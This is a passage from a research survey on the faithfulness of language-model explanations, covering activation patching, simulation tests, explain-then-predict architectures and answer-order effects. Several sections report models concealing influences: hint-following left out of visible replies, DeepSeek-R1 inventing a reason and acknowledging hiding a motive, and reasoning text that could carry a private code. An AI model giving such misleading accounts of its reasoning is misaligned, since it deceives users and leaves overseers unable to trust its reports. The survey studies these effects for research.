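Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) object in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* that removing arbitrary tokens creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training. They tested this on a small Gemma 2 model that had to judge whether statements made sense. Changing the words that made a statement illogical reversed the model's judgement. In the changed statements, Shapley values gave the changed words more weight than the rest in only 12% of cases, while activation patching did so in nearly 95%.

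Activation patching needs three runs of the model. The first uses the original question, and the second uses an altered question that leads to a different answer. The third repeats the second but restores one internal state from the first. For the state at token i and layer l, the effect is

C(i, l) = P(output | altered question, state restored) − P(output | altered question)

Suppose the alteration cuts the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.2, and restoring one state brings it back to 0.6. That state's effect is 0.4. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of the states that matter. Yeo and colleagues made one map for the answer and another for the explanation, averaged over the explanation's tokens, and compared them:

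Causal faithfulness = 1 − cosine distance(C(e), C(a))

They tested six Gemma 2 models, which all explained their answers after giving them. On common-sense questions, the instruction-tuned models scored higher on causal faithfulness than their base models. The scores out of 100 were 25 against 13 at 2 billion parameters, 39 against 18 at 9 billion, and 37 against 34 at 27 billion. CC-SHAP and causal faithfulness can disagree sharply. The tuned 9-billion model scored 89 on CC-SHAP and the tuned 27-billion model scored 15, while their causal faithfulness scores were 2 points apart.

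Neither measure takes into account what the explanation claims. An explanation that says a word counted in favour of the answer could have much the same map as one that says the word counted against it. A true explanation could also score badly, because writing several sentences takes computation that choosing a single word does not.

### Does the explanation help predict other answers?

Simulation tests, like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do use the content. The observer, another model, predicts answers to related questions once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

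Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a normalised gain of about 35%. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the second question in each pair changed at most two details. Across 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

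The averages combine very different results. The gain was 43% on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%). For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. Even with this inconsistency, a perfect observer could have reached a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 36%.

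Without an explanation, the observers expected the answer to change too often, and part of the gain may also come from correcting this bias. When the answer stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. Any sensible text that made the original answer look well supported might produce some of that improvement.

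The researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so these results combine both orders. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured each order separately. They asked three open models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had GPT-5 mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

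| Model | Explanation after the answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The two conditions differed in instructions as well as order, since the prompt asked for a concise justification in one and step-by-step reasoning in the other. The reasoning could also contain useful facts about the passage. In one example, it noted that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which helped the observer predict that the model would decline to say when that office was founded. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still added 18.2 points on average, so most of its value wasn't specific to Llama.

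*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite pattern in Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users were more useful to an observer than their reasoning traces. The important reasons may have been easier to find in the explanations, which averaged 135 words, than in the traces, which averaged 722.

Simulation would not catch the false explanation of 36 + 59. An observer who believed that the model carries the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 96 to 37 + 59. Carrying the 1 and the model's actual method would lead to different predictions only where the model makes mistakes, such as when its rough estimate is ten too high.

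### Training models to explain themselves more accurately

Models can learn to describe their own computation better than they do by default. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model and then trained a copy of it to predict the results in words (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*).

In one task, they replaced some of the model's internal states as it completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", using states from a sentence about Rome. The copy had to say whether the output would change and to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the copy had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer. The table shows how often different explainers got the whole prediction right for Qwen3-8B.

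| Explainer | Replaced states | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint affected the answer in about half of the test questions, but untrained Qwen's explanations mentioned this only 8.6% of the time. This suggests that a poor explanation doesn't prove that the model lacks access to the relevant information, since it may just never have learned to report it.

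However, the trained copies answered set questions about an experiment rather than explaining an answer they had just given. The original model also stayed fixed during training, so the copy was explaining a slightly different network from itself. And the hint task doesn't require any record of earlier computation. The copy could work out what it would answer with and without the hint, and since its weights are close to the original's, it would usually be right about the original too.

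### Comparing the visible explanation with the thinking before it

Reasoning models write a thinking block before they answer. It is only a partial record of how they reached the answer, because it is also generated text and may leave out some causes. But if the thinking relies on a hint and the visible reply gives a different reason, the reply is probably misleading.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. Some hints cited a professor's opinion, for example, and others an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the thinking and the visible reply for words related to the hint:

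| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and reply | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of "thinking only" cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and also depended on the hint. Models often mentioned the professor openly, but tended to leave out that they had followed an earlier answer or an unauthorised key. Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports a similar gap from the same experiment, with hint-related words in about 87.5% of thinking blocks and 28.6% of replies.

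These figures overstate how often models wrote a false explanation. In most of the cases from models that rarely mentioned hints, the reply was a single letter, which omits the real reason but doesn't give a false one. The word search is also crude, because "source" or "pattern" can appear in thousands of tokens of thinking without referring to the hint. And Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any the model would have chosen anyway.

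Some replies did contain invented reasons. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to option D, that diabetic patients are less prone to mineral deposits on catheters. The model chose D, and its reply gave the reason that diabetes makes urine more dilute, leaving fewer minerals to form deposits. That reason appeared nowhere in its thinking. In other cases, the same model wrote that it was following the hint.

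In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the researchers inserted text into models' thinking, so they knew one influence that a full explanation should mention. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a list after they inserted hateful reasoning. When they asked it to explain the list, its new thinking acknowledged hiding the real motive and looked for a defensible explanation. The visible reply then cited a focus on the twentieth century and on later pioneers. This example is hand-picked, but it shows that a model's explanation can omit a cause even when that cause is available to the model.

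### A report of stored states, or a plausible reconstruction?

Like a yes-or-no report, an accurate explanation may draw on stored states or be reconstructed from the text. If it were only reconstructed from the text, another capable model should be able to explain the answer just as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain with the original and replacement explanations, averaged over the top three models in each family.

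| Model family | Its own explanations | Other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from other model families provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Other models can therefore supply most of what makes these explanations useful, which favours the view that the explanations are reconstructions. But a model's own explanations did better in every family, even when the other models were stronger.

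This advantage can't come entirely from the thinking block, which a reasoning model can reread when it writes the explanation. The Gemma 3 models have the advantage without a thinking block, and GPT-5.2 kept an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning turned off.

Mayne and colleagues suggest two other sources. A model might inspect its own reasoning process, or it might have learned general facts about its own behaviour during training. For example, a model that has learned it usually gives great weight to age could cite a patient's age without inspecting how it made the current decision. The mixed order also matters here, because an explanation that came first could have shaped the answer. This might make a model's own explanations more informative for reasons that don't apply to explanations written after the answer.

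In a third task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage over Qwen3-8B seems to come from having similar internal representations, which a closely related model can share. A model may therefore explain its answers better than an outsider because it processes the question the same way a second time, without retrieving anything from the first pass.

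Unlike the cache-injection experiments, none of these comparisons shows whether an explanation draws on a stored record of the original computation or on a second computation. An explanation could also draw on both. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum, its claim about adding 6 and 9 matched a path the researchers had traced, but its claim about carrying the 1 did not. Since the school method includes both steps, even the correct claim could have come from descriptions of that method in the training text.

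## When the explanation comes first, does the answer have to depend on it?

In an ordinary reply, the answer does not have to depend on the explanation. Writing the explanation first gives the model more steps to work out its answer, and some problems are too hard to solve without them. But the model can still read the question when it answers, so it can ignore what it wrote. Since at least 2018, researchers have built systems that keep the model from reading the question when it answers. These systems can make the answer depend on the explanation, but the explanation may still leave out why the model chose that answer.

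### What the written tokens add

If a 32-layer model answers at once, it has to finish its computation within one chain of 32 layers, however hard the question is. When it writes a token first, the next pass can start from a result that took up to 32 layers to compute. With n explanation tokens before the answer, the longest possible chain is

32 × (n + 1) layers

which comes to 3,232 for an explanation of 100 tokens. A written token restarts the chain, which a result in the KV cache can't do, but it carries little information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each one passes on at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits.

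A model using Euclid's algorithm might manage three divisions in one pass, but larger numbers can need more divisions than its layers allow, and then it has to write down the remainders. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical results that written tokens increase what a transformer can compute, at least for specific constructions. A row of dots would not have the same effect, because it would give the model extra positions to compute in but carry no intermediate result back to layer 1.

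The content of the text made a large difference when Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to add fifteen numbers between 1 and 99. Before training, the model listed the numbers and then gave a total, which was right only 1% of the time. After training, it split the sum into additions of two numbers, writing running totals such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133, and was right 98% of the time. Training also changed the model's weights, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the text alone.

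### The path around the explanation

At the position where the model answers, the attention sum has two parts:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ over the question + Σ wᵢvᵢ over the explanation

The first part is the direct path from question to answer. Nothing in the architecture sets its weights to zero, so the model can compute the answer from the question as if it had written nothing. The explanation fully separates the question from the answer only if

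P(a | q, e) = P(a | e)

This means once the explanation is fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines faithful chain of thought by this equation.

An ordinary model can often give the same answer without the reasoning it writes first. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write its reasoning before answering easy school science questions. When they replaced all of the reasoning with dots, only 4.2% of the answers changed. When they replaced it with an argument for a different answer, 96.2% changed, so the text could still determine the answer.

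The name "explain-then-predict" covers both designs that have this path, as in Sun's formula, and designs that don't.

### Text that carries a computation without describing it

Levy and colleagues compare a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person will need next, but it doesn't have to record how they worked it out, and it may contain abbreviations that no one else would understand. They argue that reasoning tokens are likewise the state of a computation rather than a description of it.

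Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It starts with C₀ = 1, and each later number combines all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = Σ Cᵢ · Cₙ₋₁₋ᵢ, summed over i from 0 to n − 1

The first five numbers are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, so the sixth is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

A program that adds one number to the list at each step writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the earlier numbers to get 42, and if someone changes one of them, the result changes. But the list doesn't tell a reader about the multiplications and additions. It doesn't even fix which rule the program used, because another formula gives the same list from the latest number alone:

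Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ · 2(2n + 1) / (n + 2)

For the last step, that is 14 × 3 = 42.

The text can also leave out steps or use a private code. A program that computes two numbers at a time and writes only the second would produce 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would still report 42 after a final subtraction, but a person reading the list would think every number was wrong.

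The example proves that text can support a computation without explaining it, but not that language models use such codes. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on ordinary language pushes models to use words in their usual sense. Viteri and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They gave their trained Llama model's reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2, and as Llama's training went on, its reasoning made the correct answers more probable for these models too. GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated private code, so the reasoning was probably readable in the ordinary way. But reasoning that ends by stating the answer would help GPT-2 even if the earlier steps had played no part in producing that answer.

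### Predicting the label from the explanation alone

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built some systems that explain before answering and others that answer before explaining. Each example in their dataset has a premise, a hypothesis, a label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and a human explanation of the label. For instance, if the premise is that a man leans over a pickup truck and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck, the label is entailment and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

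The label-first system chose a label and then wrote an explanation that began with it. The explanation-first system used one model to write an explanation and a separately trained model to predict the label from that explanation alone. All of these models were recurrent networks, which predate today's language models.

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
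| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the label-first system, they counted only the 80 pairs with a correct label. They conclude that when the explanation-first system gets a label right, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons.

The systems also differed in more than the order of label and explanation. The label-first system's settings were chosen for label accuracy, while the explanation-first systems' settings were chosen for how well they predicted human explanations. Adding attention accounts for 14 of the 30 percentage points between the first and last rows. The grades measure whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful.

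A network that saw only the human explanations picked the right label 96.83% of the time. This is surprisingly high, because an explanation doesn't always determine the label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". Given the premise that a woman is in the park, this explains both why it follows that a person is in the park and why it can't be true that there is no person in the park.

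In practice, people explain different labels in different ways. Some of the workers who wrote the explanations used fixed templates, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs. The researchers replaced the 11% of explanations that matched a template, but the rest still nearly always revealed the label.

### An explanation that gives the label away

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, object that the first network has to infer the correct label before it can write an explanation for it. The second network, which predicts the label from the explanation, then only has to recognise the explanation's form. This label leakage makes the explanation post-hoc even though it comes before the answer.

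Suppose the premise is "A man sits on a bench with his eyes closed" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The correct label is neutral. In this dataset, however, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, and earlier researchers found that a network could get 67% of labels right from the hypothesis alone. An explainer that had learned this shortcut might work as follows:

1. It detects "sleeping" in the hypothesis and settles on "contradiction" in its internal states.
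2. It fills in a stock phrase for contradictions: "A man cannot be sitting and sleeping at the same time."
3. The predictor, which sees only this sentence, recognises "cannot … at the same time" and outputs "contradiction".

Three changes separate what the label depends on from the reason given:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with "Closed eyes imply sleeping" | The label becomes "entailment" |
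| Replace "sits" with "lies" in the premise | The explanation now mentions lying, but the label stays the same |
| Replace "sleeping" with "resting" in the hypothesis | The shortcut no longer applies, so the label can change |

The predictor depends completely on the explanation, and the equation P(a | q, e) = P(a | e) holds exactly. But the explanation gives the man's posture as the reason, and his posture had no effect. The real cause was a learned association between one word and one label. The explanation would pass a test that checks only whether it mentions the influential word, because it contains "sleeping".

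The bottleneck guarantees that if two questions lead to the same explanation, the predictor gives them the same probabilities for each answer. It doesn't limit how the explainer decides what to write. Shortening the explanation wouldn't prevent the leak either, because identifying one of three labels takes at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), which a single token can carry.

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, has three generators, each trained only on explanations for one label. For every pair, each generator writes an explanation supporting its own label. The stock phrases for all three labels are always present, so their presence doesn't indicate which label is correct. Another network then scores the explanations. In the simplest version, it scores each one separately, and the system picks the label whose explanation scores highest.

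In the strict version of NILE, the scoring network sees only the explanations. In the main version, it also sees the premise and hypothesis. Kumar and Talukdar point out that the network could then use an explanation's form only to tell which label it is scoring, and base the score on the premise and hypothesis instead of the explanation's content. To discourage this, they trained it to score the explanation written for a premise-hypothesis pair higher than explanations of the same form taken from other pairs. They acknowledge that it could still learn other biases. Even if the network does compare the explanations' arguments, the output doesn't explain why it scored one higher than another.

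### Selecting words instead of writing them

A system that explains its answer by selecting part of the input is less able to invent reasons than one that writes new text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues built such a system, called FRESH, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They trained a model on full texts and used it to score the importance of each word. They then kept the highest-scoring words or passage and trained a separate classifier on these extracts alone. They call the result faithful by construction because the classifier had no other text to use.

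The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The last column shows scores for the best of four versions of FRESH.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Extract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
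| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The claim of faithfulness is correct for the classifier's input, but it doesn't extend to the first model, which reads the whole text and chooses what the classifier sees. Suppose the first model recognises the title of a famous flop and gives its highest scores to the few harsh words in a mixed review. The classifier would label the review negative because of those words, but the system as a whole would have done so because of the title. Jain and colleagues say that their importance scores don't need to be faithful, and acknowledge that the method can't explain why it selected a particular extract or how the classifier used it.

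Many different extracts from a text can be enough to identify its label. People labelled 92% of film reviews correctly from FRESH's continuous extracts, and 84% from random passages of the same length. An extract's sufficiency is therefore weak evidence that it contains what mattered most in the full text.

### The case for predicting first

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two-step systems, in which a predictor sees only the explanation, with models that produce the label and the explanation together. The two-step systems did well on e-SNLI, but not on CoS-E, a set of common-sense multiple-choice questions with human explanations. The joint models' explanations were also better at indicating the correct label. The researchers conclude that an explainer needs to learn from the labels as well, because otherwise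 it writes poorer explanations and the predictor can't correct their mistakes.

In *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) went further and argued for predicting the answer first. They trained the same base model, Google's T5, in each arrangement. Their explanation-first predictor could still see the question, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost when the question is hidden. The table gives accuracy when all the human explanations were available for training.

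| Arrangement | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 options | CoS-E, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | 90.81% | 65.05% | 57.74% |
| Label and explanation together | 90.91% | 64.11% | 53.43% |
| Explanation first | 89.22% | 55.96% | 46.93% |
| Explanation first, predictor trained on generated explanations | 90.34% | 65.13% | 55.94% |

The ordinary explanation-first predictor learned from human explanations but had to use machine-written ones when tested. Training it on machine-written explanations removed most of the accuracy gap and put it slightly ahead on one task. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test explanations rather than from putting the explanation first.

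Their other argument is that the explanation-first system needs more human explanations, which are expensive to collect. With only 10% of the e-SNLI explanations, it fell to 83.87%, while the label-first system stayed at 90.81% because its predictor never uses an explanation.

Jang and Lukasiewicz also tested how often a separate model could recover the correct label from the explanation alone. On CoS-E questions with five options, it succeeded 57.99% of the time with label-first explanations and 36.15% with explanation-first ones. Like Wiegreffe and colleagues, they treat a strong association between explanation and label as a necessary property of a faithful explanation. But the label-first explainer receives a label as part of its input, so it can easily write text that reveals that label. Kumar and Talukdar see this as a leak, but here it counts as a sign of quality. For example, the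 stock phrase about sitting and sleeping would score very well on this test whenever the label was right.

Human explanations also limit how well the strict design can work. A model that read only the human explanations chose the correct answer from five options just 69.12% of the time. People usually write explanations for readers who can see the question, so they leave out much of what a predictor needs.

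### Running the explanation as a program

A computer can also carry out the explanation. Viteri and colleagues describe earlier work by Qing Lyu and colleagues (2023), in which a model rewrites the question in a formal language or code and software then runs the result. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model could write a short program that keeps dividing until the remainder is zero. Running the program would give 21.

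This closes the direct path for the final step. It also removes uncertainty about how the predictor reads the explanation, because each instruction has a fixed meaning and anyone can run the program again. A private code like the one that adds 10 would be visible in the program.

The translation from question to program remains unexplained. A reader would notice if the model computed 21 internally and wrote a program that only prints 21, but other cases are harder to detect. If a word problem doesn't specify whether a discount applies before or after a fixed delivery fee, the model has to choose. It might already favour one total and pick the reading that produces it. The program would show how that reading leads to the total, but not why the model chose that reading.

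Another approach divides the problem into sub-questions and gives each one to a separate run of the model. One run might receive only the question "What is the remainder when 1071 is divided by 462?" It can't adjust its reply to fit an expected final answer, because its input doesn't include the larger question. But some run has to write the sub-questions, and another has to combine the replies. If the run that combines them also receives the original question, it can answer directly without using the replies.

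### Training a model to answer from its own reasoning

Viteri and colleagues kept ordinary language but removed the question before the answer. Their model reads a question, writes reasoning up to a fixed length, and then has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The reward during training is

R = ln P(a | e) − ln P₀(a | e₀)

Here a is the correct answer and e is the model's reasoning. P₀ and e₀ are the probability and the reasoning from the untrained model. The reward is positive when e makes the correct answer more likely than e₀ did. A penalty also keeps the text close to what the untrained model would write, which discourages the model from reasoning in a private code.

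For comparison, the researchers trained a version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Question removed | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
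| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Removing the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average and by 13.2 on MMLU. Part of this drop may come from the training method. On GSM8K, a variant that left out one part of the gradient reached 62.2% without the question, only 1.1 points below the version that was given it.

To check how much each version relied on its reasoning, the researchers deleted or altered parts of that reasoning. On average, accuracy fell 8.9 points further when the model couldn't see the question than when it could, and on ARC-Challenge it fell 25 points further. On the addition task, the version that could see the question lost slightly more. That version had a direct path from question to answer, but it still relied on its running totals, probably because fifteen numbers are hard to add in one pass. A task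 can therefore make the answer depend on the reasoning even when the model can see the question.

A model trained this way could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to fit. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim full faithfulness. In one of their tasks, the model can't copy the whole answer into its reasoning, because it has only 50 tokens to prepare for predicting the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article. In the question-answering tasks, the answer easily fits, but they argue that the model can't reliably solve the problem before it starts writing. This is plausible for the long sums but less so for a science question whose answer the model may already know.

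### Hiding the question without deleting it

Wang and colleagues expect that training a model from the start to answer from the reasoning alone could produce reasoning that simply reveals the answer. Their method, CASE, therefore begins by training the model on ordinary examples and three altered kinds. The first pairs a question with reasoning for a different answer, and the model has to give the answer that the reasoning supports. The second adds a misleading hint to the question but keeps the reasoning and answer the same. The third removes the question. On the altered examples, the model learns only from the answer, not the reasoning.

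When the trained model starts its answer, the software sets its attention to the question to zero. The keys and values of the reasoning tokens stay in the cache, and the model computed them while it could still read the question. If h stands for these stored states, the guarantee is

P(a | q, h) = P(a | h)

This is weaker than the same equation with the text e in place of h. As Li's experiments with cached rules showed, later tokens can store a conclusion that their text doesn't express. Even if the direct path is blocked, an answer could depend on the states stored at the reasoning tokens without depending on the text.

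One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that information about the question can reach the answer through the stored states. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, they changed the question but kept the written reasoning the same. When they masked the whole question, 65% of the answers changed, compared with 22.6% without masking. They attribute this to the model having trouble keeping to the right decision when too much of the question is masked. But random guessing between two answers would change only about half of them, so some information about the new question probably still reached the answer.

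In most of their tests, the researchers masked only part of the question, so the model could still see the options in multiple-choice questions and a fifth of the tokens in yes-or-no questions. With this partial mask, CASE had an average accuracy of 74.88% across three models and four datasets, almost the same as the 74.80% average for the strongest competing method in each case. On StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.6% with the partial mask but 71.4% with the whole question masked. When the researchers deleted the question instead of masking it, accuracy on the easy science questions fell slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

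The more strictly a design makes the answer depend on the explanation, the fewer chances the model has to correct an error in the explanation. Accuracy on intact reasoning doesn't fully capture this drawback. An ordinary model that makes a mistake in its reasoning can sometimes recover by going back to the question. CASE trains the model to follow whatever reasoning it gets, even towards a wrong answer, and then prevents it from rereading most of the question.

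## What changes when only the order is switched?

Researchers can ask a model the same question twice, once with the explanation before the answer and once with it after. Explaining first greatly improves accuracy on sums that the model can't do in one pass. On many other questions it makes little difference, and on some it makes answers slightly worse. Individual answers often change even when average accuracy hardly changes.

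Two papers from 2022 found early signs of this pattern. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, included a control whose worked examples gave the answer before the reasoning. On school maths problems, the model then did about as well as with no reasoning. Seeing reasoning in the examples was therefore not enough, and the gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended on writing the reasoning before the answer. Xi Ye and Greg Durrett compared both orders on reading and inference tasks and found that neither was consistently better.

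### Accuracy

Order matters most when a question needs several steps. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked models to put them into a formula, such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B got 91.8% right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

The results are more mixed for models that read images. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions the same and swapped only the order of the "answer" and "rationale" fields in the output. One task was e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI in which an image replaces the premise.

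In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose actions for cars and robots. They call the two orders "think-then-act" and "decide-then-explain". One driving model from their company, Li Auto, had been trained on both orders in equal shares, so they could switch the order without changing the weights. They also switched the order for two general video models, without extra training.

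| Task | Model | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers hidden in a passage | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 91.8 |
| Image contradicts a statement (F1) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.1 | 79.2 |
| Image supports a statement (F1) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| Easier questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| Video questions (MMVU) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| Video questions (VideoMME) | Video-R1 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
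| Driving directions (F1) | Li Auto, trained on both orders | 74.0 | 71.7 |

Answering first gave higher scores in all six video comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. On harder questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.0% when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first, but there were only 70 of these questions, so the difference was only three answers.

Explaining first can lower accuracy, because the answer may follow a mistake in the explanation. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the model LLaVA had to say what some orange vehicles at an airport were for. It correctly chose "air traffic" when it answered first, but when it explained first, it wrote that the vehicles were probably shuttles or trucks and then chose "shuttle".

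Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in a driving model trained only to think first. Its F1 score fell from 72.1 to 11.8 when they replaced its reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene, and to 16.8 when they kept its reasoning but randomly reversed the directions in it. The score rose to 73.9 with more concise and better organised reasoning, slightly above the 73.5 of a version that used no reasoning. Thinking first therefore makes the decision depend on the quality of the text, but it is not harmful in itself.

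Formatting also affects these scores. Liang and colleagues report that untrained models made more formatting errors when they explained first, such as replying that none of the options applied. Software that looks for a label can't score such a reply properly, so some of the differences in score may be unrelated to reasoning.

Order can be hard to separate from the rest of a prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a short prompt that asked for reasoning first, the model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. With a long interview-coaching prompt that included the instruction "Lead with specifics", it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply first recommended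 walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

Jo blames the order, but the prompts differed in many other ways. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the answer. The model may have been justifying the answer it had already written, or the other instructions may have interfered. These trials also ran without a thinking block, which could have let the model reason before answering under either prompt.

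### Agreement between answers

Two orders can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. On Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, Qwen2.5-VL had to choose which of two images fitted a caption:

| Correct image | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42.5% | 71.5% |
| Second | 82.5% | 55.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.5% |

Explaining before answering greatly reduced the model's bias toward the second image but barely changed its average performance. For the two rows, the answers in the two orders agreed only 66.5% and 71.5% of the time.

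Some of this disagreement could come from asking for an explanation at all. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps to measure this effect. The study gave three models the profile of an American adult and asked how much that person would support affordable housing near home or two miles away. Each model answered the same prompts with a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choices in the two formats with explanations matched the choice alone, across 360 comparisons per model and format.

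| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The mismatches in the first column must have causes other than the explanation of the same choice, such as the changed request or random variation between runs. Each run also covered several questions, so an explanation of one choice may have affected a later one. For Phi-4, these causes changed about a fifth of the choices.

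Explaining first lowered agreement by a further 17.0 points for Qwen, 9.1 for Phi-4 and 33.9 for Gemma. These differences are a rough estimate of the effect of writing the explanation first. Repeating the choice-only condition would have made them more reliable by showing how often a model makes the same choice twice.

The changes didn't always lean in one direction. On a four-point scale, explaining first lowered average support by 0.161 for Qwen and 0.356 for Gemma. For Phi-4, 15.3% of choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so its average fell by only 0.011, and a comparison of averages would have missed nearly all of the changes.

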